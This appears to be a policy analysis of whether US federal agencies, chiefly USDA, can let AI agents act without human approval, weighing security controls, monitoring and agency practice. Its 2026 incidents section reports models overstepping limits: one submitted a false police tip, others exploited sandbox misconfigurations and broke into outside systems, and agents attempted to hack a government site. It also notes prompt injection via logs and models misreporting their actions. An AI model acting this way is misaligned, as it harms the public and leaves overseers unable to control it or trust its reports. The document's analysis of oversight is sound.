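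The state could have afforded to have investigators review all of the roughly 67,700 cases beforehand. At an hour per case, the work would have occupied about 20 people for the 22 months of automatic findings. Instead, the state had to review nearly all of the cases later, refund more than $20.8 million, and eventually pay a $20 million settlement.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. A later state law barred it from finding a claimant guilty of fraud without human verification, according to an Associated Press report in the AI Incident Database.

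A 2026 AI agent could read an employer's letter or notice that a claimant's explanation made sense. MiDAS was much cruder, so its error rate doesn't show how often a modern agent would be wrong. But a better agent would still have followed the quarterly wage rule if the agency had told it to, and would still have lacked the data that never loaded.

### Drop the review or strengthen it

People can draw two opposite lessons from this. One is that review catches so little that agencies may as well drop it. Rojas cited a shortage of resources, but the low catch rate supports his conclusion better because it would apply even to an agency with plenty of staff. This argument is persuasive for tasks such as patching, where the agent may be better than the reviewer and technicians can usually undo a mistake.

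In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies from around the world and found that they rely on people to do things that, according to most research, people cannot do reliably. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because the promise of human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to low-level staff.

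Green nevertheless opposes simply abandoning human oversight. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a high-stakes decision and to show evidence that its planned human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. In his view, an agency that cannot show that its reviewers catch errors should not use the algorithm for that decision. Green would therefore treat a lack of reviewers as a reason to keep the agent away from the task, while Rojas treats it as a reason to let the agent act alone.

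His proposal would also need staff to write and defend these justifications, and USDA had trouble documenting even the reviews that federal rules already require. But as with an authorization to operate, an agency would do this work for each system rather than for each decision. If the proposal were limited to high-stakes decisions, an IT office could still automate its patches.

For decisions that remain with people, the evidence supports fewer and better reviews. Reviewers need time, information from a source other than the agent, and the authority to challenge bad rules as well as bad results. They also need feedback on their performance. An agency can plant known errors among the items they review, as the researchers did, and measure how many they catch.

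The result could change the staffing calculation. If the 28 hurried reviewers in the hypothetical office caught only a quarter of the errors, about the same share as Biro's physicians, and the seven who have half an hour per case caught 60 percent, the 28 would stop 1,250 errors a year and the seven would stop 1,500.

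## Whether security controls can replace a human reviewer

An IT office may not be able to spare even seven careful reviewers. Rojas wanted to rely on security controls instead, and named six: a risk management framework, network analysis, a demilitarized zone, minimal privileges, zero trust and continuous monitoring. All six were common in IT security before AI agents existed.

Federal officials can find advice on applying such controls to agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six cyber agencies from five countries wrote it, including two from the US, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

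In their nonbinding guidance, the six agencies recommend most of the controls Rojas listed. But they also want people to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, and they count human oversight among the "essential prerequisites" for using agents. Until security practices mature, they advise organizations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies treat human approval as one control among several, whereas Rojas offered the other controls as a reason to do without it.

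### Six controls and one agent

Suppose USDA lets an AI agent read security logs (automatic records of activity on computers and networks), open a repair ticket when a machine needs attention, and disconnect a computer from the network if an intruder seems to have taken it over. If the agent disconnects the wrong laptop, a food inspector can't file a report that afternoon. If it misses a real intrusion, the intruder has more time to steal data.

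Most of the work in a risk management framework happens before the agent starts. People list what could go wrong, choose and test controls, and then a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. NIST guidance calls for a complete review before anyone accepts a risk, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *2025 Audit of the CFPB’s Information Security Program* (2025). For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying each action by its likely impact and whether anyone can reverse it. USDA might then let the agent isolate laptops but not the servers used to pay farmers. The framework leads to that decision, but other controls have to enforce it. The framework also covers only the errors people thought of and the systems they put through it. USDA left out most of its known AI uses.

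Network analysis shows which machines connect to which. It might reveal that a forgotten test computer links the log store to the payment system, so technicians can close the path before an agent or an intruder finds it. It also shows which machines others depend on, so technicians can see that isolating the login server could lock out a whole building, while isolating a laptop would affect one person. The analysis prevents mistakes that come from not knowing the network, as long as somebody keeps it current. An agent also changes the network, because each tool and data source it uses adds a possible way in.

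A demilitarized zone, or buffer network, usually has one firewall facing the internet and another facing the department's internal systems. A public website can sit in the buffer, so an intruder who takes it over still has to get past the inner firewall. Outbound traffic can also go through a relay in the buffer, which blocks destinations the department hasn't approved.

The log-reading agent needs nothing from the internet, so the relay can block all its outside traffic. Logs can contain text written by outsiders, and attackers sometimes hide instructions in text they expect an AI system to read. An agent that followed such instructions could not send data out through the relay, but it could still isolate the wrong laptop, because that happens inside the network.

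Least privilege, which Rojas called "minimal privileges", would let the agent read logs but not change them, and isolate laptops but not servers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to change files. A user asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. Although the user isn't in the IT group that should control those logs, the agent deletes them, which narrower permissions would have prevented.

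Permissions also have to stay narrow. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an organization checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

Least privilege prevents the log-reading agent from deleting evidence or shutting down the payment server. But when the agent has to choose between two laptops, it has permission to isolate either one, so least privilege doesn't prevent it from isolating the wrong one.

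Zero trust adds a check each time the agent requests an action. Before the agent can isolate a laptop, a central service confirms that the request comes from the registered agent, that its permission is still valid, and that the laptop belongs to the group it may isolate. A stranger using a stolen identity may fail these checks, and so would the real agent if an administrator had withdrawn its permission a minute earlier. Systems that check permission only at startup can miss that change. Zero trust checks establish only that the agent has permission to isolate the laptop, whereas a human reviewer would consider whether isolating it is the right decision.

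Continuous monitoring checks the agent's actions against rules or its normal behavior. If an agent that usually isolates three computers a day isolates 40 in ten minutes, the monitor can pause it and alert someone. This limits the damage from a runaway error. Wrongly isolating one laptop a day would look normal, though. A missed intrusion would be even harder to notice in the agent's record, because the agent took no action. Finding it would take another detection tool or a person who rechecks some of the alerts the agent dismissed.

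With all six controls in place, the two main remaining errors are isolating the wrong laptop and missing an intruder. Isolating the wrong laptop is easy to fix, since its owner will call the help desk and a technician can reconnect it. Missing an intruder is serious, but human analysts miss some too, and having a person approve every isolation wouldn't reveal the ones the agent failed to propose. A cautious office might still want approval because the six agencies recommend it for similar actions, such as system resets. But for ordinary laptops, waiting for approval could do more harm than an occasional mistake, so Rojas's controls could reasonably replace approval, provided that someone regularly checks a sample of the dismissed alerts.

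### The same controls on a loan agent

Suppose USDA puts the same controls on an agent that refuses farm loan applications. A farmer paid off a tractor loan in March, but the agent uses an older credit record that still lists the debt. It calculates that the farmer can't afford the new loan and sends a refusal.

| Control | What it checks | Why the wrong refusal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework | Whether an official accepted the system's risk | The official agreed to let the agent refuse loans |
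| Network analysis | Which systems the agent can reach | The agent needs the loan file and the credit record |
| Demilitarized zone | Traffic between the department and the internet | The letter goes out through an approved channel |
| Least privilege | Whether the agent has permission | Refusing loans is its job |
| Zero trust | Who is asking, and whether permission is current | The right agent is working on the right file |
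| Continuous monitoring | Whether behavior breaks a rule or looks unusual | One more refusal looks normal |

None of the six controls in the table has malfunctioned. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, NIST considers a control effective if it works as intended and produces the desired outcome for a system's security and privacy requirements. By that standard, all six could be rated effective even if the farmer loses a planting season, because judging the farmer's finances correctly is not a security requirement. The controls limit what an agent can access and do, but they don't test whether it makes good decisions within those limits.

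At the July conference, Rojas described USDA's confidential crop forecasts as a tempting target for hackers because they can affect how people trade commodities such as grain, GovCIO Media & Research reported. His controls would help keep a forecast secret until its release, but they wouldn't detect errors in it.

The six agencies recommend requiring the agent to stop and ask when it is unsure. That rule might not help the farmer either, because the old credit record is clear and complete and gives the agent no obvious reason for doubt.

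Monitoring could detect a pattern of bad refusals. If the agent's refusal rate jumped from 20 to 35 percent in a week, an alarm could go off, but someone would still have to open the files to find out whether the agent or the applicants had changed. If the agent had misread credit records since its first day, the monitor's normal rate would already include those mistakes. Someone also has to act on a change, even an obvious one. Michigan let its automatic fraud findings continue for months after their number had soared.

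Some technical controls check the content of a decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend confirming the most important facts against several sources and using additional agents to cross-check results. USDA could block any refusal based on a debt that the lender's current record shows as paid. That check would have blocked the refusal in this farmer's case, and it would work on every file without a reviewer.

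This addresses the loan problem better than anything on Rojas's list, but it works best for facts that another database can confirm. Deciding whether a bad harvest was a one-off or the start of a decline takes judgment. A second agent might reach a different conclusion, or repeat the first agent's mistake if both use the same outdated record. Loan officers would also have to help write the rules and update them when lending policy changes.

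### What "report back" can prove

Suppose the log-reading agent writes a short end-of-day report. According to the report, it reviewed 2,000 alerts, isolated three computers, opened 12 repair tickets for other machines, and found nothing wrong in the other 1,985.

Most of this is easy to verify. Network records can confirm that the agent isolated three computers, the ticket system can confirm the tickets, and an access log can show that the agent opened every alert. None of these records can confirm that the agent was right to dismiss the 1,985 alerts.

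The agent's own report is weaker evidence than these records because the same system did the work and described it. If the agent misread an alert, it will probably repeat the mistake in its report. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that language models can fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible answers, and that some AI systems have given false information about their actions. They recommend independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system logs. They also advise against letting agents write to those logs, which would let an agent change them to match its report.

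A person or a program then has to read the logs. If each alert leaves 40 lines, the agent produces 80,000 lines a day, and a person who spent two seconds on each would need about 44 hours to read them. The six agencies warn that agent logs are often long and repetitive, so the useful parts are hard to find, and that agents may act faster than people can monitor them. The monitoring may also not cover some of the tools an agent uses.

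Software can do much of the work of comparing the agent's report with the logs. If it found mismatches for 1 percent of 2,000 alerts, a person would have 20 cases to examine, which would take two hours at six minutes each. But this comparison only catches inaccurate reporting. If the agent misjudged an alert and accurately reported dismissing it, the report and the logs would agree, so the software wouldn't flag the alert for a person to review.

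A reviewer has to examine some alerts from scratch to find the ones the agent misjudged. At six minutes each, a random sample of 60 a day would take six hours, and checking the mismatches would fill the rest of one person's working day. Reviewing all 2,000 alerts would take 200 hours, or 25 people. On these assumptions, Rojas is right that monitoring and reports can save a great deal of work. But one reviewer is still needed, mostly to check the agent's judgment, because the logs can't show whether it judged an alert correctly.

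Errors are harder to trace when several agents share a task. If one agent plans the work, another finds the records and a third acts on them, the logs may be scattered across all three. A reviewer could then see that a farmer received the wrong payment but not be able to tell which agent caused it.

### Whether monitoring saves staff

The example leaves out the people who have to install the monitoring, decide which events trigger an alarm, investigate the alarms and test whether the controls still work. This work depends more on the number of systems than on the number of actions, so it can take much less time than approving every action. But an agency can't eliminate it, and recent staff losses at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) show what can happen when an agency cuts too far.

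The bureau supervises companies that offer financial products and collects complaints from their customers. At the start of 2025, about 65 people worked on its information security program, and about two-thirds of them were contractors, according to the Federal Reserve OIG, the watchdog for both the Federal Reserve and the bureau. In February the bureau lost its contract support for continuous monitoring, security testing and program management. By the end of the month, contractors made up only about a quarter of the people who remained. If no employees had left by then, the number of contractors had dropped from about 43 to about seven.

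Government employees who supported the monitoring program later left too, so it wasn't operating during significant parts of the April to October 2025 audit. The bureau's overall security rating fell from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale. Its agency-wide risk management program was also on hold, because the chief risk officer and others had left in March and nobody had replaced them.

In Will's paraphrase, Rojas gave a lack of contract support as one reason for doing without a human in the loop. But at the bureau, losing contractors helped stop the monitoring that he would rely on instead. Another of his conditions is a good risk management framework, and the bureau's framework also suffered when people left. USDA's security score of 4 in 2025 matched the bureau's a year earlier, so a good score does not guarantee that the controls will survive the next round of cuts.

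The cuts don't explain all of the auditors' findings. The auditors identified 35 systems running with an expired authorization or none at all. For 21 of these, the bureau had relied on memos accepting the risk without a documented analysis, and officials had signed 19 of those memos before February. The federal scoring method also changed in 2025, from 37 measures to 25, with a new one on risk strategy, so part of the drop in the rating may reflect the change in method.

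The bureau's managers complained that the audit gave a "misleading impression" of lax security and said that many of the systems were very low risk. The inspector general replied that most of them had a moderate risk rating. The managers still accepted all six recommendations. To restore its monitoring, the bureau sought more people. It looked for staff it could move from other offices and planned a new contract for early 2026.

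Later reports don't suggest a quick recovery. National Mortgage News' *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs* says the inspector general concluded, in a semiannual report covering October to March, that neither the Federal Reserve Board nor the bureau still had an effective security program. That conclusion came from the 2025 audits, so it isn't new evidence about the bureau, but the board's poor result is another reason not to blame the contract cuts alone. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Terminations of the 2025 Security Control Reviews for Three CFPB Systems* (June 2026) reported that the office had ended its reviews of three bureau systems, at least one of which had been running without an authorization.

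The Education Department is a less certain case. Its IT office shrank from 92 employees in January 2025 to 44 after layoffs that spring, according to FedScoop's *Education CIO office lost more than half of its employees*. The department's inspector general found nobody left in the units responsible for cybersecurity policy and legally required security reviews. The department had also ended about $6 million in contracts for the office.

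The department disputes the suggestion that it stopped doing this work, saying it has continued to meet its legal duties for more than a year. It also says the inspector general stopped counting staff two weeks after the layoffs and so missed employees whom the department later ordered back to work. The inspector general had to estimate staffing from Microsoft software because the department withheld data, and couldn't verify the department's claim. The case shows that an agency can lose the people who do security reviews, but not that the reviews stopped. If the department is right, the case may even support Rojas, because far fewer people would have kept the essential work going.

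An agency that can't staff either approval or monitoring could cut some of the work instead. USDA, for example, could stop requiring a form so that no one has to monitor its processing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering whether to reduce or eliminate low-value work instead of giving it to an agent, because that may carry less risk.

### What agents did in 2026

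AI companies test their agents under many technical controls, but in 2026 several disclosed that agents had still done things nobody intended. In one case, as in the loan example, the agent did something its instructions had not clearly forbidden.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted an invented tip on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders while Anthropic was using it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), was that it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal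 data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

An AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to Philadelphia police, but the police website's spam filter caught it before detectives saw it, according to the Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The control that prevented harm therefore belonged to the recipient and was designed for junk mail. A person asked to approve the tip would almost certainly have refused.

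After-the-fact review did much worse. Philadelphia police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic took that long to detect and report the false tip even though it knows its models better than any federal agency could. An agency that reviews its agents' work afterwards should set a deadline for the review, especially if the agents can contact the public.

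OpenAI similarly disclosed on 25 September that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Associated Press). The information was public, and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the commission's passwords, seen private data or changed anything.

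Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, announced a more serious finding the same day. Agents "appearing to originate from OpenAI" had tried and failed to break into a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, omits that qualification. The department checked and found no effect on its website or databases, so it could still investigate an incident after losing so many IT staff. It isn't clear whether the department had noticed the attempt before Transluce announced it.

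Transluce also found unwanted activity aimed at other federal agencies and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, though it couldn't clearly trace all of this to OpenAI. It found some of the details in data on the open web. OpenAI was conducting its own review, but outsiders still found activity it had not disclosed.

These cases are weak evidence of how often an agent at USDA would go wrong. They come from developers' tests and internal uses, where companies may give models unusual tasks or more freedom than an agency would. The companies also run a very large number of tests, and an error rate can't be calculated from a few bad incidents. In September, after separate incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic judged that its models had behaved badly but had kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they did. It considered such behavior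 unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

In those incidents, the models left an honest record of what they did, but they still broke into outside systems. This matters for Rojas's plan because such a record lets a company find out what happened only afterward, and only if someone looks.

### Tighter limits on access

A supporter of Rojas could reply that the companies gave their agents too much access, and that "minimal privileges, minimal role" would have prevented the trouble. This is correct for the false police tip, because a model with no live internet access can't submit a form to a police website, whatever its instructions allow.

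Anthropic responded in much this way. In August it described a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a search through records of recent internal tests. The search found no case of a model breaking through the company's standard isolation software to reach outside resources. It did find that people had made mistakes in setting up the isolation and that models had exploited them, though without compromising any outside system. This is good evidence for strict isolation and for having someone check the settings.

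The monitor might not have caught the false tip. Anthropic designed it to detect attempts to escape a test or gain unexpected internet access, but the model that wrote to the police was supposed to have internet access. Bot Mutiny reported that, by the time of the October disclosure, Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

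USDA could do the same with the log-reading agent, which doesn't need the internet. Removing access is harder for an agent that deals with the public. An agent that decides loans must be able to read credit records and affect what the farmer receives, and those same powers let it do harm. USDA could still limit them by letting the agent prepare a refusal but not send it. Least privilege would then protect the farmer from a wrong refusal, as long as a loan officer read the file and decided whether to send the refusal.

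## How other federal agencies answer the same question

Federal agencies, and sometimes officials in the same department, disagree about when an AI system may act without a person's approval. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

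Brookings puts the growth in AI use cases since 2024 at 69 percent, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105 percent and counts 56 agencies. They agree on the 2025 total but start from different 2024 totals. OMB's comparison begins with 1,757 uses, and Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130.

These figures don't show how many systems act without prior approval. The evidence for that comes from policy documents, inspections and officials' remarks at conferences. Conference remarks are the weakest evidence because they don't commit an agency to anything, but most of the positions in the table are based on them.

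| Agency | Position | Reason given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department | Let AI make "benign decisions" alone | Too many carriers for people to check | Conference remark; policy of unclear status |
| Customs and Border Protection | Keep a human in the loop | Security threats and responsibility | Conference remark; agency directive |
| Energy Department | Keep people involved | None | Conference remark |
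| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | Don't replace people | The work is too complex | Conference remark |
| FBI | Go slowly with agents | Tools are not transparent enough | Conference remarks |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Make little use of agents | None | Conference remark |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Use only certain models | Predictable output | Conference remark |
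| Veterans Affairs | Leave checks on chat tools to the user | Fast access to the tools | Inspector general's report |

### Letting AI make small decisions

The Transportation Department has come closest to agreeing with Rojas. In May 2026 Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several of its units, said that for some uses there was no option "but for the human to get out of the loop", FedScoop reported. One of those units, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, handles about 500,000 inspections a year, but there are around 7 million drivers, and the agency expects that many fraudulent carriers escape inspection. AI agents could start document requests to carriers and take over other low-risk tasks.

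Rojas blamed a loss of resources, but Saini's problem would exist even with a full staff. Saini said that otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor". If agents sent carriers one document request a year for each driver, people would have to approve 7 million requests. At half a minute each, that would take about 32 people. The department could probably find them, but they would prevent little harm, because a carrier that receives an unnecessary request only loses some time finding papers.

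This is true only if a person decides what happens when a carrier doesn't reply. Michigan's fraud system also began with a questionnaire, and many people who never saw it were later charged with fraud. Saini limited his proposal to "benign decisions" and said the government must be able to explain why it made a decision.

The department's written policy is more cautious. DOT 1351.41, an order on the department's internal use of AI, calls for human oversight in each of five phases, from design to disposal (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). If staff use AI for a "final DOT action document", a term the order doesn't define, a qualified and responsible employee must review and validate the results. In general, the order requires more oversight for AI that people use often, over a long period or with greater impact.

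Saini's proposal could fit within these rules. A request for documents is probably not a final action, and oversight during deployment could mean watching an agent without approving each request. A unit can also seek a waiver if it has a "compelling business reason". The chief data and AI officer must justify refusing a waiver but can grant one without justification.

Another provision would have the department automatically destroy generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days, which could make later review harder. Staff would have to move any federal records to another system first, but a reviewer investigating a complaint two months later might find only what someone had saved. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report its model's false police tip.

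It is unclear whether the order is in force. The posted file is dated 26 August 2026 and has an image of Secretary Sean Duffy's signature, but its effective date is given as "JULY XX, 2026". A companion order on data management, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT 1351.34A* (2026), appeared in final form in July, but no final version of the AI order seems to be public. The AI order is therefore better evidence of what the department intends than of what it requires. In its official *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the U.S. Department of Transportation "fully embraces" OMB's "pro-innovation" approach.

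### Drafting rules with AI

The department also plans to have AI draft federal regulations. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, ProPublica reported the next month. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days and said that producing one with Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes.

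Employees would stay in the loop by checking the drafts. A proposed rule also normally goes through White House review and public comment before it takes effect, so more people could spot an error than with a loan refusal. But one employee who attended understood that the job would become proofreading. The experiment by Beck and colleagues showed that people are much worse at catching misapplied definitions than wrong digits. Errors in a safety rule are more likely to resemble misapplied definitions.

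One employee recalled that Gemini's sample in the demonstration seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the part with legal force. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, according to a staff member, but the rule was still unpublished in January, so outsiders couldn't judge its quality.

Another Transportation official expects people to have an even smaller role. Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity chief at the department's transit agency, told an AI summit in January that many see humans as a "choke point". He predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Though not a plan, his prediction is close to Rojas's proposal.

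### Keeping people involved

Ajay Phogat, the Customs and Border Protection (CBP) adviser who spoke at the same summit as Rojas, defended human involvement on security grounds. He said AI could make defenses that people had thought extremely secure "meaningless", Will reported. He also compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, because "you are still responsible for the consequences".

Phogat's first point counts against Rojas's plan, because Rojas would rely on those defenses when no person approves an agent's actions. Intruders who get past them might take over an agent and use its powers. A human approver could stop some of the resulting actions, but only ones that looked wrong. Phogat offered no evidence of how often the defenses fail.

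CBP's written rules support his position. Its AI directive says staff should "review and verify any AI-generated content" before they share it or act on it, according to Briefly's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI*, a second-hand summary. This comes close to requiring a human in the loop, though "should" is weaker than "must".

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP, barred staff at all its agencies from relying on AI output as the "sole basis" for law enforcement actions or for denying government benefits, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. If USDA had the same rule and it covered loans, an AI agent could not deny a farmer a loan by itself. But the rule might allow a denial after an employee only glanced at the file, since the AI output would no longer be the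 sole basis.

DHS revised the directive in September 2026. The new version mostly follows the old one, but it lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a rule is no longer a rule if officials can waive it.

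Bowman exaggerates a little, because a waiver must still be consistent with the law and government-wide policy. But he points out that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiration date. OMB requires a public summary and yearly certification for waivers of its rules, so DHS has made its own rules easier to waive than OMB's.

It is less clear that officials at the Energy Department and the Medicare agency agree with Phogat. Melody Bell, acting director of an Energy Department business center, said at Saini's conference, "We'll never take the human being out of the equation." Tiffany Swygert, an IT official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, said the agency would never replace humans because its work is "too complex". Neither is quoted as saying that a person must approve each action. An agency could keep all its employees and still let AI agents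 act without prior approval, so Rojas might agree with both officials.

Bell's promise also doesn't describe everything the Energy Department does. The department uses AI in place of a large coding and development team to speed up its emergency reporting. The chief information officer of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is part of the department, expects gains from AI to lead to workforce cuts, whereas USDA made its cuts first.

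### Going slowly or limiting the tools

The FBI is cautious about agents but not about AI in general. Katie Noyes, its chief AI officer, said her staff get excited about agents "and then we come back to reality", because the bureau needs more transparency from the available tools, according to FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026). In April, Trish Janke, an FBI technology official, gave more general reasons for moving slowly, GovCIO Media & Research reported. The FBI must follow attorney general guidelines that protect civil liberties, and it needs vendors with security clearances, which she said makes even a chatbot much harder to introduce.

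By August, however, the FBI had approved 139 AI uses, compared with the 50 in its January inventory, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). None of the nine high-impact uses that the inventory listed as deployed had completed the required risk management. The FBI may have made progress since then, but the Justice Department missed the April deadline and had not posted an update by August.

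Dustin Goetz, chief information officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), said in May that the agency makes little use of AI agents' features and that "we're not planning on it". He gave no reason in the published remarks. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* that in September ICE was planning an AI assistant to give staff secure access to language models. That plan is compatible with Goetz's statement, because a chatbot doesn't have to act by itself.

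Much of ICE's other AI suggests where people should look. An ICE official said that Palantir's software provides leads but does not tell the agency whom to arrest. The software works much like USDA's map of poultry farms. The official said officers make an arrest about 80 percent of the time when the system identifies a location, up from about 30 percent with its predecessor. Those figures don't show whether the arrests were justified.

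Another ICE tool was supposed to find recruits with law enforcement experience for a four-week online course, but its errors put undertrained recruits in the field, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin's AI blunder floods streets with unprepared ICE agents*, which cites two officials who spoke to NBC News. It is unclear what checks ICE made before sending them. ICE wanted 10,000 new officers, and one person could read 10,000 résumés in about half a year at five minutes each, a small effort compared with the risk of putting undertrained officers on the street.

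The NNSA limits which AI models its staff use. Bill Watkins, its director of federal IT management, said at Rojas's summit that this lets the agency "trust exactly what these models are going to produce", with "continuous monitoring". A short list of approved models is easier to test, and staff can learn each model's weaknesses. But "exactly" is too strong, because language models can give different answers to the same question. The NNSA's approach is compatible with Rojas's, since he also wanted monitoring and an approved model could still act without a human in the loop.

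### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) relied on people to check the output of its AI chat tools but did little else to make them safe for clinical work. It gave staff two general-purpose tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which clinical staff used to draft medical notes and summarize patients' care. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), which covers October 2025 to February 2026, counted 135 prompts (instructions to the AI) that employees had shared in one app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes.

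VA was also testing Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. VA classed it as high-impact, so it had to go through testing, monitoring and the other practices that OMB requires. The chat tools did not have to meet these requirements, although staff used them for similar work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasized the user's responsibility. The inspector general rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than find existing pages.

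This left the employee who requested a note as the main check on it. The inspector general cites research on AI-written clinical notes that found a 1.5 percent rate of invented content and a 3.5 percent rate of omissions. Of the inventions, 44 percent might have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the omissions, 17 percent were major. A doctor who was at the appointment may notice both kinds of error, but a doctor reading a summary of someone else's notes can easily miss what the AI left out.

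VA also had no way to identify records that staff had written with AI. The inspectors searched VA's patient safety reports, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. The tools may have caused few problems, or staff may not have recorded AI's role when something went wrong. The inspector general identified a risk to patients but did not document any harm.

Rojas's proposal would fail under these conditions because people can't review AI's work afterwards if they can't find it. Labeling the work takes little effort compared with reading it, and agencies should label it before letting an AI agent act alone.

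VA's reasons had more to do with speed than staffing. One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This fits the OMB memorandum's call to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. VA accepted two of the three recommendations outright and the third in principle, and plans to carry them out by April 2027.

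The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. They used standardized prompts that colleagues had reviewed and checked the output against the original material. Clinicians could do the same with a patient's file if they had tested prompts and enough time.

### Agents already at work

No federal agency appears to have published results from AI agents that make decisions about people without prior approval. Some agencies use or test agents, but the known examples mostly prepare work for a person or run in isolation. NASA uses agents to prepare recommendations on whether a mission is ready to fly safely. The Department of Health and Human Services listed uses of agents in its 2025 inventory.

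The State Department has tested agents on sorting malware in isolated environments. An official there hinted that AI could analyze malware more than 75 times faster than people, according to FedScoop's *AI agents*. Rojas's case is strongest for this kind of security work, but speed alone doesn't show that the analysis is correct. Amy Ritualo, the department's acting chief data and AI officer, sees agents as an "executive assistant" and wants "a lot of guardrails", FedScoop reported.

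Some agencies may let agents act first without having published the results. The inventories are self-reported, the Defense Department doesn't have to submit one, and the FBI's numbers show how quickly an inventory can become outdated. But Rojas cannot yet point to a federal agency that has tried his approach and measured the errors.

### Task, law or staffing

Staffing explains less of the disagreement than Rojas's remark suggests. The Transportation Department had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees by January 2026, or about 7 percent, according to ProPublica. That is about a third of USDA's percentage loss, yet Transportation officials have made the proposals most similar to USDA's. Saini would want agents to send document requests even if the department had lost no employees.

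A staff shortage can also lead an agency to do less with AI rather than supervise it less. At Rojas's summit, Natalie Buda Smith, the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy, said that staff often propose more AI experiments than the Library can support, because it gives each one a lot of help. The Library therefore limits the support it provides. An experiment is easier to postpone than a farm loan, however, so the same approach may be harder for USDA.

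The law explains more of the differences between agencies, especially at the FBI and DHS, whose decisions can take away people's freedom. But agencies also interpret the same rules differently. Brookings found that ICE marked AI uses as not high-impact if their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while CBP, which is also part of DHS, marked such uses as high-impact. CBP later downgraded a traveler identity tool without giving a reason and deleted the risk information it had published, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

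The officials differ mostly because they were discussing different tasks. Saini was talking about document requests, while Phogat was worried about attacks on the systems that guard the border. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said that his agency can tolerate a lot of risk because it does research, where AI helps it find out within days that an idea doesn't work. A failed loan decision doesn't help a farmer the way a failed experiment helps a researcher. The officials might disagree much less about the same task. Phogat might let an AI agent ask a trucking company for its papers, and Saini has not proposed letting one take a truck off the road.
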